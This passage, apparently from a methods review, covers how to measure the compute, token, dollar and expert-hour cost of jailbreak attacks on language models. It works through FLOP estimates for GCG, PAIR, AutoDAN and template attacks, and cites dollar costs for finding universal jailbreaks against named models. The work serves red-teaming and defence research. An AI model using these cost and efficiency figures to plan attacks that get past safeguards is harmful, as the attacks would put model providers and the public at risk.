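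Some researchers prefer to combine success and resource use in a single score. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives a successful attack full marks if it needs no extra steps, and otherwise subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the number of extra steps. A failed attack scores zero however many calls it used, so the score ignores the compute used by failed attacks, which may be the largest part of the total. The size of the penalty also reflects a judgement about how much an extra call matters, and a different penalty could change the ranking.

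*TRACE* (2026) divides the average budget used per request by the success rate, which gives the budget used per successful jailbreak, including what was used on failures. It then divides the figure with a defence by the figure without one. In the earlier invented example, adding a filter raises the number of target calls per success from 18.3 (1,100 calls for 60 successes) to 90 (1,800 calls for 20), a ratio of 4.9.

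The ratio has no unit, but it still depends on the unit used to calculate it. In the same example, counting all model calls, including the filter's, raises the ratio from 4.9 to 6.5. The attacker doesn't supply the filter's compute, so 4.9 is the better measure of the attacker's extra effort.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) sets separate limits on the number of strategies an attacker may try and the number of turns in each conversation. It measures the time to the first jailbreak and also derives a single score from this. Publishing the separate counts beside any such score lets readers apply their own weights.

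### Models behind an API

Reasoning models generate text before they answer, and providers of commercial models often hide this text but charge for it. A call to the target model can therefore use thousands of tokens that never appear in the saved response. Many APIs return a count of these tokens with each answer, and researchers should save it.

The limit on response length also matters because it affects how many tokens one call can use. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 128,000 tokens per response from Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 30,000 from Grok 4.5 and 8,192 from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so one call could use almost 16 times as many tokens on the first two models as on Gemini. The paper reports possible truncation in fewer than 0.1% of cases under the lowest limit, so the difference probably had little effect on the success rates.

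A provider can also change the model behind a name. He et al. used dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, which should stay fixed, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro they used whatever version the interface offered at the time. The filters around a model may change even if the model name is dated, so the dates of the experiment belong in the log.

| Difficulty | What researchers can log |
| --- | --- |
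| Hidden reasoning | Reasoning tokens reported by the provider, the reasoning-effort setting and the token limit |
| Prompt caching by the provider | Cached and uncached input tokens |
| Responses reused from the researchers' own files | New responses and reused ones |
| Automatic retries | Requests sent, responses received, errors and timeouts |
| Several answers to one request | Responses as well as requests |
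| Changes to the model or its filters | The exact model name, any version date, and the first and last day of testing |
| No access to power data | Tokens and elapsed time, with energy marked "unknown" |

Retries are easy to miss because many software libraries repeat failed requests automatically. When a request times out, the provider may still have generated a response and charged for it. Comparing the log with the invoice can reveal usage that the log missed.

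Automatic logging is safer than adding up calls afterwards. *Proteus* (2026), a study of attacks on add-on skills for AI agents, routed every call to an outside model through a proxy, a program that forwards and records requests. The logs covered the attacker, the target and the models that audited the skills. The reported experiments cost about $125 in total.

### Money and its short shelf life

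Resources that have no physical unit in common, such as tokens from different models, rented GPUs and people's working time, can be added together by their cost in money. This total is useful to readers who want to know whether an attack is affordable or worthwhile. The attacker can see the cost on an invoice, but it depends on the provider, the date and any discounts.

Timm and colleagues calculated the cost of each attempt from the tokens used and the API price. In July 2026 they tested 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks, looking for "universal" ones that worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas of harm. They found 63 for Grok 4.5, at an average of $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278 each.

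In their estimates, the price also depends heavily on the attacker's strategy. A careful attacker tests each candidate on eight requests and runs the full test of 103 only if at least half succeed. To find one universal jailbreak for chemical-weapons requests, this attacker would spend about $102 on Grok 4.5 and $307 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skips the short test would spend $719 on Grok and $3,300 on Gemini.

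Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimate with 95% confidence that finding one would cost at least $14,200 in each area, assuming one exists among the kind they tested. This bound applies only to their search method, and a different method might be much cheaper. They describe their estimates as a relative comparison and "not an absolute price" for attackers who lack their tools.

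Dollar figures also go out of date quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches the score, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. In one example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from $0.30 to $0.0004 per question in under 18 months.

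Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found token prices falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026, and by about 52% after adjusting for quality. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, which partly explains why their figure is so much larger.

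These differences matter for an attack because researchers can switch to a cheaper attacker model of similar ability, but can't replace the target without changing the experiment. If Epoch AI's average applied, $1,000 of attacker calls would cost about $77 a year later. At Zhu's rate for unchanged models, $1,000 of target calls would still cost about $900. The $77 figure is especially uncertain because benchmark scores may be a poor guide to how well a model writes attack prompts.

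Researchers should report input, output, cached and reasoning tokens for each model, along with the amount paid and the date of the prices. Readers can then recalculate the cost at current prices, which they can't do from a dollar total alone.

### Expert hours

Expert hours are the time people spend developing an attack. They don't depend on computer prices, but they vary with people's skill, tools and prior knowledge. Only the testers and their employer can record these hours. They matter most for well-defended models, where a successful attack may take a lot of manual work but few calls to the model.

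The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has published some of the best-known figures. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes how long the institute's team took to find universal jailbreaks:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two models released six months apart | about 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Biological misuse and other harmful requests, same model | about 10 minutes (other requests) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) |
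| Recent models from different providers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the first comparison as a 40-fold difference in expert effort for certain categories of malicious request. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls it a "roughly 40-fold improvement". The comparison by type of request is a reason not to apply that number to a model's safeguards as a whole.

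The two times in the 40-fold comparison may also cover different kinds of work. Davies explains that the team broke the earlier model with a public attack it already knew. The ten minutes therefore exclude the time somebody else spent developing that attack. If the seven hours included a search for a new method, part of the difference is the extra time it takes to invent an attack rather than apply an existing one.

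Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". The published comparisons omit the number of testers, so seven hours could mean seven hours of work or several times that. They also omit the number of calls, the computing resources and the variation between testers. Times from different years are hard to compare because attackers' methods improve. The institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so its times show differences in effort and don't establish that any model is secure.

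Timm and colleagues' results suggest how much expertise can replace computation. One experienced tester chose 500 combinations from the same pool of techniques as the random search. Of these, 385 (77%) were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random combinations. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The dollar estimates come from the random search, so they don't include the benefit of the tester's experience or the cost of the tester's time.

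Experiments can also require human labour after the computation. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) examines Anthropic's use of Claude Mythos Preview to find software vulnerabilities. About a thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The average cost per finding was therefore under about $833 if there were 24 findings, or $417 if there were 48. These figures exclude the hours people spent checking the findings and removing duplicates, so the cost of a confirmed vulnerability is unknown.

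Some studies count the testers' queries instead of their hours. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tests filters for Anthropic's models, includes only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the filters. The rule removes people who used their access for ordinary work. It could also remove a skilled tester who rarely triggered the filters, so a study that uses such a rule should report how many queries it excluded.

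A useful record of human effort lists how many hours each tester spent, including testers who failed, along with their experience, the attacks and tools they started with, and when they stopped.

### Units for common research questions

The table gives the minimum for each question. Any study that uses an API should also log the model version and dates.

| Research question | Minimum set of units |
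| --- | --- |
| Which attack succeeds with the least exposure to the provider? | Target calls and blocked calls |
| Which black-box attack is most efficient overall? | Target, attacker, filter and judge calls, with input and output tokens for each model |
| Which attack on an open-weight model needs the least computation? | FLOPs for each component, split into optimisation and sampling, plus target calls |
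| Could a particular adversary afford the attack? | Tokens for each model, dated prices, hardware costs and expert hours |
| How quickly could someone break a new model? | Wall-clock time, the amount of parallel work and expert hours |
| How much human skill does the attack require? | Hours and experience of each tester, target calls, and the tools and attacks available at the start |
| How much harder does a defence make an attack? | The attacker's scarce resource per success, with and without the defence |
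| Can another group repeat the experiment? | GPU-hours and GPU type for local models; calls, tokens and cost for API models |
| What was the environmental impact? | Kilowatt-hours for the whole project, PUE and the carbon intensity of the electricity |

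## Deciding which costs belong to an experiment

Once researchers have chosen their units, they have to decide which work to measure. The system boundary separates the activities that a compute record includes from those it leaves out. Suppose a group spends two weeks on versions of an attacker model that it abandons, a week training the final version, and an afternoon running the attack. Depending on where it draws the boundary, the group could report an afternoon, just over a week, or just over three weeks.

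Researchers should decide which compute to count before they measure any of it, because afterwards they will know which choice makes their own method look better. They can list every activity that the result depends on and mark each one as counted, left out or unknown, with a reason. They should then use the same list for every method they compare. "Unknown" needs its own mark because readers will take a blank or a zero to mean that the activity used no compute.

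### Prompts that already exist

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) compared five attacks by the total FLOPs needed to produce a jailbreak, including those used by every model that takes part in the attack. They point out that a lookup table of ready-made jailbreaks would still count as a zero-FLOP attack. Copying a prompt from the table takes no computation, even though filling it may have taken months.

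They call this a trivial example, but add that two of their five attacks, AutoDAN and PRS, also rely on prompts or suffixes that somebody prepared earlier. PRS was the best attack in their comparison on both success and FLOPs. Its ASR averaged 89% over ten models, against 28% for GCG and 13% for PAIR. PRS does much more than look up a stored prompt, since one of its jailbreaks of Llama 2 7B took about 100 TFLOPs, and about 6,000 when the prompt also had to pass a filter for unnatural text. Still, some of its lead may come from earlier work that the FLOP totals leave out, and we can't tell from those totals how much.

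*Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists the GPU time that several attacks needed to generate their suffixes. Running GCG separately on 100 prompts for each of three models took about 64 hours on A100 GPUs, while the attacks that need no optimisation are listed as zero. Zero is correct for suffix generation but would be wrong for the whole attack, because it leaves out the target's responses and the work of devising the method.

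Leaving out the effort of writing a prompt template is a more serious omission if the template stops working after a few months, because each use then accounts for more of that effort. Boreiko and colleagues argue that ready-made prompts have limited value because developers will probably patch newer models against them. Results from He and colleagues give this some support. CodeAttack's templates succeeded on 89% of requests against GPT-4o but 33% against GPT-5, although the two tests used different requests and judges.

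### Spreading a fixed cost over its uses

The fixed cost of a method is what somebody spends once to build it, and the marginal cost is what each further use adds. A lookup table has a marginal cost near zero and a fixed cost that nobody recorded, so its marginal cost is misleading on its own. The two combine as follows:

cost per use = fixed cost / number of uses + marginal cost

*Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) reports both training and per-use compute for MAMJ, an attack on models that read images as well as text. Training MAMJ's components took 6.34 billion "equivalent tokens", a unit that puts text and image generation on one scale, and each use takes another 1.42 million. IDEATOR, a rival attack, needs no training but takes 2.13 million per use.

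| Number of uses | MAMJ, millions of equivalent tokens per use | IDEATOR, millions of equivalent tokens per use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 64.8 | 2.13 |
| 1,000 | 7.76 | 2.13 |
| 8,930 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 11,760 | 1.96 | 2.13 |
| 100,000 | 1.48 | 2.13 |

The methods change places at the break-even point, where the savings per use have paid back the training:

break-even uses = fixed cost / difference in marginal cost = 6,340 million / (2.13 million − 1.42 million) ≈ 8,930

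The paper spreads all of MAMJ's training compute over 11,760 uses, and on that basis MAMJ takes about 8% less compute overall than IDEATOR. The saving would be 33% if the paper counted only the marginal compute of each use. The 8% saving would disappear if IDEATOR's compute per use were a tenth lower, because MAMJ would then need about 12,800 uses to break even. The 11,760 uses also come from seven evaluation settings. For somebody who needed only one setting, at an average of 1,680 uses, MAMJ would take 5.2 million equivalent tokens per use, more than twice IDEATOR's figure.

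Nobody knows how often other people will use an attack, so researchers should report the fixed and marginal costs separately and let readers calculate the total for their own number of uses. They also need to say what counts as a use. In the 64-hour figure above, GCG optimises a new suffix for every request, so the optimisation is a marginal cost of about 13 minutes per request. Optimisation is instead a fixed cost for each model when an attack produces one universal suffix per model.

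To work out when training an attacker model saves compute overall, training and queries must be measured in the same unit. *TROJail* (2025) reports that its attacker model took about 1,500 minutes to train on four A100s, or 100 GPU-hours, and then needed an average of 6.54 queries per attack, counting all the models involved. ActorAttack, which needs no training, averaged 26.72. TROJail therefore saves about 20 queries per attack, but the number of attacks needed to offset its training depends on how much GPU time a query takes. It would take about 17,800 attacks at one GPU-second per query, or about 1,780 at ten.

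Some papers leave out the compute used for one-time preparation. *One Leak Away* (2025) and *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) both compare attacks by the average time to generate one prompt, "excluding any one-time preprocessing or auxiliary training cost". In *One Leak Away*, the new attack takes around three minutes per prompt and GCG takes about ten. That saves nearly 12 hours over the 100 requests tested, so the new attack is faster overall only if its preparation took less time than that. It may well have, but the paper doesn't report the preparation time.

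### Training, tuning and failed runs

Training an attacker model takes compute only once if the model is then used unchanged, but studies classify this work differently. AutoDAN-Turbo begins with a warm-up phase in which it collects strategies. He et al. count the target's responses in that phase toward the target-call budget. *TROJail* lists AutoDAN-Turbo among the methods that need training, and reports that it takes far longer to train than TROJail does. Both treatments are defensible, but a reader who combined figures from both papers could count the warm-up twice or miss it.

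The same split applies to failures. Attempts that the target refuses are part of running the attack and belong in the marginal cost, while abandoned versions of the attack are part of developing it and belong in the fixed cost. Boreiko and colleagues tried several ways of adapting each attack to their filter and reported only the best. Their FLOP totals cover generating a jailbreak, so they don't include the search for that version.

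As with CodeAttack's templates, the search matters little to someone who downloads the finished attack, but a good deal to a defender. Reporting development compute separately serves both readers. It also shows whether researchers spent weeks tuning their own method but ran competing methods at default settings.

*Sockpuppetting* recovers the compute of "every reported run" from the cluster's job scheduler records. The same records would normally include runs left out of the paper. Those runs are much easier to identify if researchers label their jobs as they go than if they sort through months of unlabelled jobs afterwards.

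### Work on a substitute model

In a transferred attack, researchers optimise a prompt on a substitute model whose weights they have, then send the prompt to the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues did this with GCG.

As a rough estimate from their formula and average text lengths, one GCG step with 128 candidates takes about 13 TFLOPs on a 0.5B substitute model, and a response from an 8B target takes another 4. Optimising directly on the 8B model would take about 210 TFLOPs per step. Transfer therefore reduces the computation by more than 90%, but counting only the target's computation would include just 4 of the 17 TFLOPs and exaggerate the saving.

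The record has to name the substitute model, since its size determines most of the total compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues describe the substitute as an 8B model in the set-up but as a 0.5B model in the results. The same optimisation would take 16 times as many FLOPs on the larger model.

The compute used on prompts that failed to transfer also belongs in the total. These were the large majority of prompts in this experiment, since the success rate was 15%. If researchers send the same prompts to several targets, they only need to optimise the prompts once and can divide that compute among the targets.

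### Judges that guide and judges that score

A judge's compute can belong to the attack or to the evaluation, and a useful test is whether the attack would have sent the same prompts without the judge. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' version of PAIR, the attacker model uses the judge's verdict to write the next prompt, so the judge's compute belongs to the attack. He and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the quality of one response per request after the attack had ended, so those calls belong to the evaluation.

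A judge that guides an attack can also increase the use of other models. He et al. built an attack, ReCode, and tested it with and without the kind of prompt screening that ReNeLLM uses. Averaged over five targets, ReCode made 19.0 attacker calls per request and succeeded on 77.6% of requests with the screening, compared with 7.0 calls and 81.0% without it. The screening therefore added an average of 12 attacker calls per request.

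The hardest case is a judge that only stops the attack at the first success. It doesn't change any prompt, and a real attacker could read the responses instead, but without it the attack would use its whole budget on every request. The best solution is to report the judge's calls on a separate line and explain what the judge was used for.

The choice can change a comparison drastically. The table sets the earlier estimate for one step of the template attack, against a 7B target with an 8B judge, beside the same estimate for GCG:

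| Boundary | Template attack | GCG with 128 candidates | GCG relative to template attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge left out | 3.5 TFLOPs | 187 TFLOPs | 53 times |
| Judge counted | 35.5 TFLOPs | 219 TFLOPs | 6 times |

Counting the judge multiplies the template attack's compute by ten but adds only 17% to GCG's, so it shrinks the ratio of GCG's compute to the template attack's. Because neither attack uses the judge's verdict to write prompts, the ratio without the judge better describes the attacks, while the ratio that includes it describes the experiment.

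Readers can't always tell which costs a published total includes. Ehghaghi and colleagues include the judge's compute in their formula for every attack. But they report that the template attack takes nine TFLOPs to reach 50% success against the Tulu3-8B base model, which is less than a single judge call would take. Their totals therefore seem to leave the judge out or count it in some other way.

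### Pretrained models taken as given

Almost every attack experiment uses models that someone else trained. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should estimate training compute under the EU's AI Act. In one example, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs to train. Ten GCG steps on each of 200 requests, at the 219 TFLOPs per step given above, take about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. Including the training of even one small model would make the total about 170,000 times larger and hide every difference between attacks.

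Researchers can reasonably leave out the attacker model's original training when the model already existed and anyone can download it. The record should still name the exact model, because a stronger attacker model may need fewer calls. Any further training they do themselves counts as fixed compute.

It is less clear what to count for distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% as much training compute. Epoch AI objects that policies typically count only the student's training. For an attacker model made this way, researchers should name the teacher and count its outputs, which they had to generate or buy. They should also count the teacher's training if they trained it for the project.

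### Seven principles from AI regulation

Regulators have met the same boundary problems, because some laws impose duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute or money to build. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles for such laws:

1. Count everything the developer spends on a project, including data preparation, teacher models and discarded versions.
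2. Leave out the cost of open resources that the developer gets free from others. It is often impossible to trace, and the resources are available to everyone anyway.
3. Leave out activities undertaken only to reduce risks to society, if they don't also make the model more capable.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical, as with queries to another company's closed model.
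5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that exceeding either one triggers the duties.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

Their example of a misleading boundary is DeepSeek-V3. Its developers reported direct costs of under $6 million, which excluded the cost of training its teacher model, DeepSeek-R1.

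Several of the principles carry over well to attacks. Casper and colleagues add to the second principle that regulators may want to count open resources if the same developer released them recently, for example within six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model and then leave its compute out of the total for the finished one. A research group could do the same with jailbreak templates by publishing them in one paper and using them in the next without counting the compute that went into them. The sixth principle is based on the observation that data written by people costs money but uses no compute, which is also true of prompts written by people. But Casper and colleagues exclude human labour from their definition of development, so a report on an experiment with hand-written prompts needs an extra line for working hours.

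Casper and colleagues were responding partly to an *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. The Forum recommends leaving out discarded versions and recomputation, which means repeating calculations during training to save memory. It counts separately trained models together only if the developer has also trained them jointly, and it lets developers choose a calculation method to suit the context. Casper and colleagues argue that these four rules are loopholes that could let developers omit substantial parts of their work. They agree with the Forum that approximations should be allowed. The Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%.

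The Forum's case for excluding compute is strongest for recomputation. It wants a measure that tracks a model's capability, and repeating a calculation to save memory doesn't make the model more capable. Its case for excluding discarded versions, that information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model", is weaker, because a developer who trains ten versions and keeps the best has learned something from the other nine. Researchers who try ten variants of an attack also learn from the ones they discard.

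The European Commission takes a position between the two. If a developer generates 100 samples of non-public synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Failed experiments don't count if people only learned from them.

| Item | Casper and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Suggested rule for a safety experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
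| Discarded versions and failed experiments | Count | Leave out discarded versions | Leave out if only people learned from them | Count on a separate line |
| Recomputation to save memory | Count | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Rejected synthetic data | Count | No specific rule | Count if the data are not public | Count |
| Training of a teacher model | Count | No specific rule | Leave out | Name the model; count if trained for the project |
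| Existing open model used as a starting point | Leave out if free and from others | No specific rule | Count | Name the model; leave out its training |
| Safety testing | Leave out if it only reduces risk | No specific rule | Leave out | Count |

### Why safety work counts in a safety experiment

The exemption for risk reduction makes sense for a legal threshold. Suppose new duties begin at 10²⁶ FLOPs and a developer has used 9.8 × 10²⁵. If safety tests counted, another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs of testing would put the developer over the threshold, and the easiest way to avoid the duties would be to skip the tests. The threshold is also meant to identify capable models, and testing a model for dangerous behaviour doesn't make it more capable. The European Commission exempts evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its weaknesses) because it considers them purely diagnostic.

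The same rule would leave almost nothing to report for a safety experiment. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities such as training models to refuse criminal requests and testing them for national security risks. The first is a defence and the second is often an attack experiment. Readers need to know how much compute each used in order to compare methods or repeat the work.

Compute thresholds and experiment reports also create different incentives. A company near a threshold might do less safety work if the compute for that work counted toward the threshold. Researchers who publish an attack or a defence usually face no such threshold, but they benefit when their method appears to use little compute, so an exemption would reward them for shifting compute into the exempt category. Casper and colleagues also worry about this kind of gaming, and would require developers to justify each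 exemption in a report that others can audit.

Counting the compute used for safety work could discourage that work if reviewers treated a large total as a fault. A group that tests its defence against ten adaptive attacks will use far more compute than one that tests against a single old attack, and its results will be more trustworthy. Researchers can reduce this risk by reporting the compute needed to use a method separately from the compute they used to test it.

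## Counting the operations an attack performs

A language model's arithmetic is so regular that the model's size and the length of the text are nearly enough to estimate the FLOPs. The estimate takes one multiplication, and most mistakes come from multiplying the wrong numbers.

### The standard estimate

Most of a model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. When a token passes through the model, each of these parameters multiplies one number, and the model adds the product to a running sum. That makes one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about two FLOPs per parameter per token:

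forward FLOPs ≈ 2 · N · T

N is the number of parameters and T is the total number of tokens the model reads and writes. An 8B model that reads a 50-token prompt and writes a 200-token answer performs about 2 × 8 billion × 250 = 4 trillion operations, or 4 TFLOPs.

A backward pass does two jobs at each matrix. It works out how the chosen score depends on the numbers that entered the matrix, which it needs in order to continue to the layer before, and how the score depends on the parameters themselves. Each job takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass:

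backward FLOPs ≈ 4 · N · T

A forward and a backward pass together take about 6 · N · T operations, where N is the number of parameters and T is the number of tokens. A gradient-based attack changes only the prompt, so software that skips computing gradients for the parameters can halve the operations in the backward pass. This saves little for GCG, which makes one backward pass and a hundred or more forward passes per step.

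Boreiko and colleagues use the same estimate for their FLOP totals and take the forward part from a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues. *Fast and Accurate Model Scaling* (2021), a paper on image-recognition networks, instead uses "flops" to mean multiply-adds, as is common in its field. A multiplication and the addition that follows it then count as one operation, so every total is half what it would be here. A compute record should state its convention, because readers can easily mistake a factor of two for a real difference between methods.

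Models turn each input token into numbers by looking it up in a table, which involves no multiplication. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer and colleagues therefore leave the table's entries, called embedding parameters, out of their parameter counts. They use 7.50 billion parameters for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.70 billion for Gemma 3 1B. The sizes in the models' names are higher than these counts, by 7% for Llama and 43% for Gemma. Some models use the same table again to produce their output, which does involve multiplication, so researchers should check for this before they subtract it.

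### Where the estimate fails

The simple formula ignores the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of studying how models scale, includes this work in its formula for training compute. With the factor for a forward pass in place of the one for training, the formula is

forward FLOPs = 2T · [L(4d² + 2Sd + 3dh) + dV]

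where L is the number of layers, d the width of the model, h the width of the inner part of each layer, V the number of different tokens the model knows, and S the length of the text. Every term except 2Sd counts parameters.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so the extra term adds the equivalent of about 262,000 parameters for each token in the text. That is less than 1% of the total for a text of 250 tokens and about 7% for 2,000. At roughly 29,000 tokens it equals the rest of the forward pass, and at 128,000 it is about 4.5 times as large. Software that avoids comparing tokens with later ones does about half of this extra work. The simple formula is fine for short prompts and answers but can be badly wrong for attacks that fill a long context or for models that reason at length.

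A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its blocks of parameters. For such a model, N should be the number of active parameters, which are those a token passes through. If a model has 100 billion parameters and uses five billion per token, using the full count overstates the FLOPs by a factor of 20. The two gpt-oss models in the Fair ASR study are mixture-of-experts models, so the sizes in their names are a poor guide to the FLOPs needed to attack them.

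The simple formula also overestimates compute when prefixes are cached, because it includes reading the prompt again for every answer. Beyer and colleagues count 3.2 TFLOPs for reading a GCG prompt on Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8 TFLOPs for writing a 256-token answer. Fifty answers to one prompt therefore take about 193 TFLOPs with caching and 350 without it.

Lower precision leaves the count unchanged but reduces the resources each operation needs. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran their judge, an 8B Llama model, with 4-bit weights. By the formula, it performs as many FLOPs as it would with 16-bit weights, although the weights take up about a quarter of the memory. Reports should therefore give each model's numerical precision next to its FLOPs.

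Researchers who run the models themselves can check their estimates with the neural network library PyTorch, which has a tool that counts the operations in a forward pass. *ScAn-Bench* uses this tool for models that handle images as well as text, measuring one sample and multiplying by the number of samples. For an attack, measuring one step and comparing the count with the formula would be enough. A large difference usually means someone miscounted the tokens or forgot to account for the cache.

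### One step of three attacks

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested a template attack, their version of PAIR, and GCG with 128 candidates per step. The template attack sends the request in one of several fixed wrappers, so all a step needs is a response from the target:

template step = 2 · N(target) · T(response)

T(response) covers the prompt and the answer. PAIR adds a call to its attacker model:

attacker-model step = 2 · N(target) · T(response) + 2 · N(attacker) · T(attacker)

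GCG runs one forward and one backward pass to find promising changes to the prompt, then runs a forward pass for each of K candidates. The backward pass is worth two forward passes, so the search takes as much arithmetic as K + 3 forward passes:

gradient-search step = 2 · N(target) · T(candidate) · (K + 3) + 2 · N(target) · T(response)

A judge adds 2 · N(judge) · T(judge) to any of the three.

For a target with eight billion parameters, we can assume 250 tokens for a prompt and its answer, 100 for a candidate, and 2,000 for the judge, in line with the average lengths in Ehghaghi and colleagues' paper. Their attacker model has seven billion parameters. It reads about 200 tokens of instructions and the latest prompt and response, then writes a new prompt, so 500 tokens is a reasonable assumption.

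| TFLOPs per step, 8B target | Template | Attacker model | Gradient search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target's response | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Attacker model | – | 7 | – |
| Forward and backward pass for the gradient | – | – | 5 |
| 128 candidates | – | – | 205 |
| Total without the judge | 4 | 11 | 214 |
| Judge | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Total with the judge | 36 | 43 | 246 |

Computing the gradient takes only about 2% of the operations in a gradient-search step. Nearly all the rest go to trying out candidates, so halving the number of candidates would almost halve the total, while computing gradients more efficiently would make no noticeable difference.

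Excluding the judge, ten steps take 40 TFLOPs for the template attack, 110 for the attacker model and about 2,140 for gradient search. A request that succeeds in fewer steps takes less.

### A check against published costs per step

Beyer and colleagues give the average compute used by five attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. BEAST builds a suffix from tokens it samples during the search, and REINFORCE-GCG is a variant of GCG that also generates and judges answers as it runs.

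| Attack | TFLOPs per optimisation step | TFLOPs to read the final prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoDAN | 1,600 | 12 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | 1,400 | 2.9 |
| GCG | 330 | 3.2 |
| BEAST | 220 | 2.4 |
| PAIR | 97 | 2.4 |

Beyer and colleagues' GCG used 512 candidates per step. With 128 candidates, a step would take about 84 TFLOPs, compared with 210 for the search in the worked example. The two figures have the same order of magnitude, and nearly all of the difference comes from the number of tokens. Working backwards from 330 TFLOPs gives about 43 tokens per candidate, although the whole prompt has more than 200. Beyer and colleagues allow for caching, so they presumably count only the uncached tokens in each candidate.

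AutoDAN computes no gradients, but one of its steps takes about five times as much arithmetic as a GCG step because it tries 128 prompts of around 800 tokens each. Processing those prompts takes about 1,540 TFLOPs, which is almost the entire figure in the table. The number and length of the candidate prompts affect an attack's compute far more than whether it uses gradients.

PAIR takes 97 TFLOPs per step here and 11 in the worked example. The attacker model here has 13 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, but that would less than double the attacker's share of the compute, so most of the difference must come from longer text. If the attacker model accounts for nearly all of the 97 TFLOPs, it processes about 3,500 tokens per step. A record therefore needs to include the average length of the attacker model's calls as well as the model's name.

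### Risk-compute curves

FLOPs per step become useful once they are combined with success rates. A risk-compute curve plots the share of requests that have succeeded so far, which Ehghaghi and colleagues call the risk, against the average FLOPs used per request. It resembles He and colleagues' curve of ASR against target calls, but uses FLOPs instead of calls.

Suppose an attack takes 4 TFLOPs per step and runs on 100 requests. It succeeds on 30 at the first step, 20 more at the second and 10 more at the third. All 100 requests need the first step, so the first point on the curve is 4 TFLOPs and 30% risk. Only 70 need a second step, which raises the average compute per request to 6.8 TFLOPs and the risk to 50%. Fifty need a third, which raises the average to 8.8 TFLOPs and the risk to 60%.

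Compute to 50% risk is the point where the curve crosses one half, or 6.8 TFLOPs in this example. If an attack never reaches 50% within its budget, the value is infinite. Average efficiency summarises the curve as risk per TFLOP, which in this example falls from 0.075 after the first step to 0.068 after the third. Average efficiency can still be calculated for attacks that never reach 50%, so it is useful for comparing weak attacks on strong models.

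Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped every attack after ten steps, so an infinite value means "not within ten steps". In one place they make a stronger claim, that GCG prompts transferred from a smaller model cannot cross 50% "regardless of the attack budget". The curve flattens after the first few steps, which makes a later success less likely, but ten steps can't rule it out.

### Results on ten models

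Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the three attacks on models from three families. The Tulu3 models are the same 8B model at four successive stages of training: the base model, then the model after training on example answers (SFT), on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (RLVR). They used three sizes of Qwen2.5 to show the effect of scale. From Qwen3, they used a 4B model, a version of it with extra safety training by reinforcement learning (SafeRL), and an 8B model used only for transferred prompts.

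Against the Tulu3 base model, where all three attacks reached 100% on HarmBench, compute to 50% risk was 59.3 TFLOPs for gradient search, 11.2 for PAIR and 9.2 for the template attack. The whole set of experiments was repeated on JailbreakBench's 100 requests, with these results:

| Compute to 50% risk in TFLOPs (ASR after ten steps) | Gradient search | PAIR | Template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
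| Tulu3 base | 60.0 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.0 (100%) |
| Tulu3 SFT | not reached (34%) | not reached (40%) | 51.8 (51%) |
| Tulu3 DPO | 482.9 (58%) | 88.6 (74%) | 37.1 (73%) |
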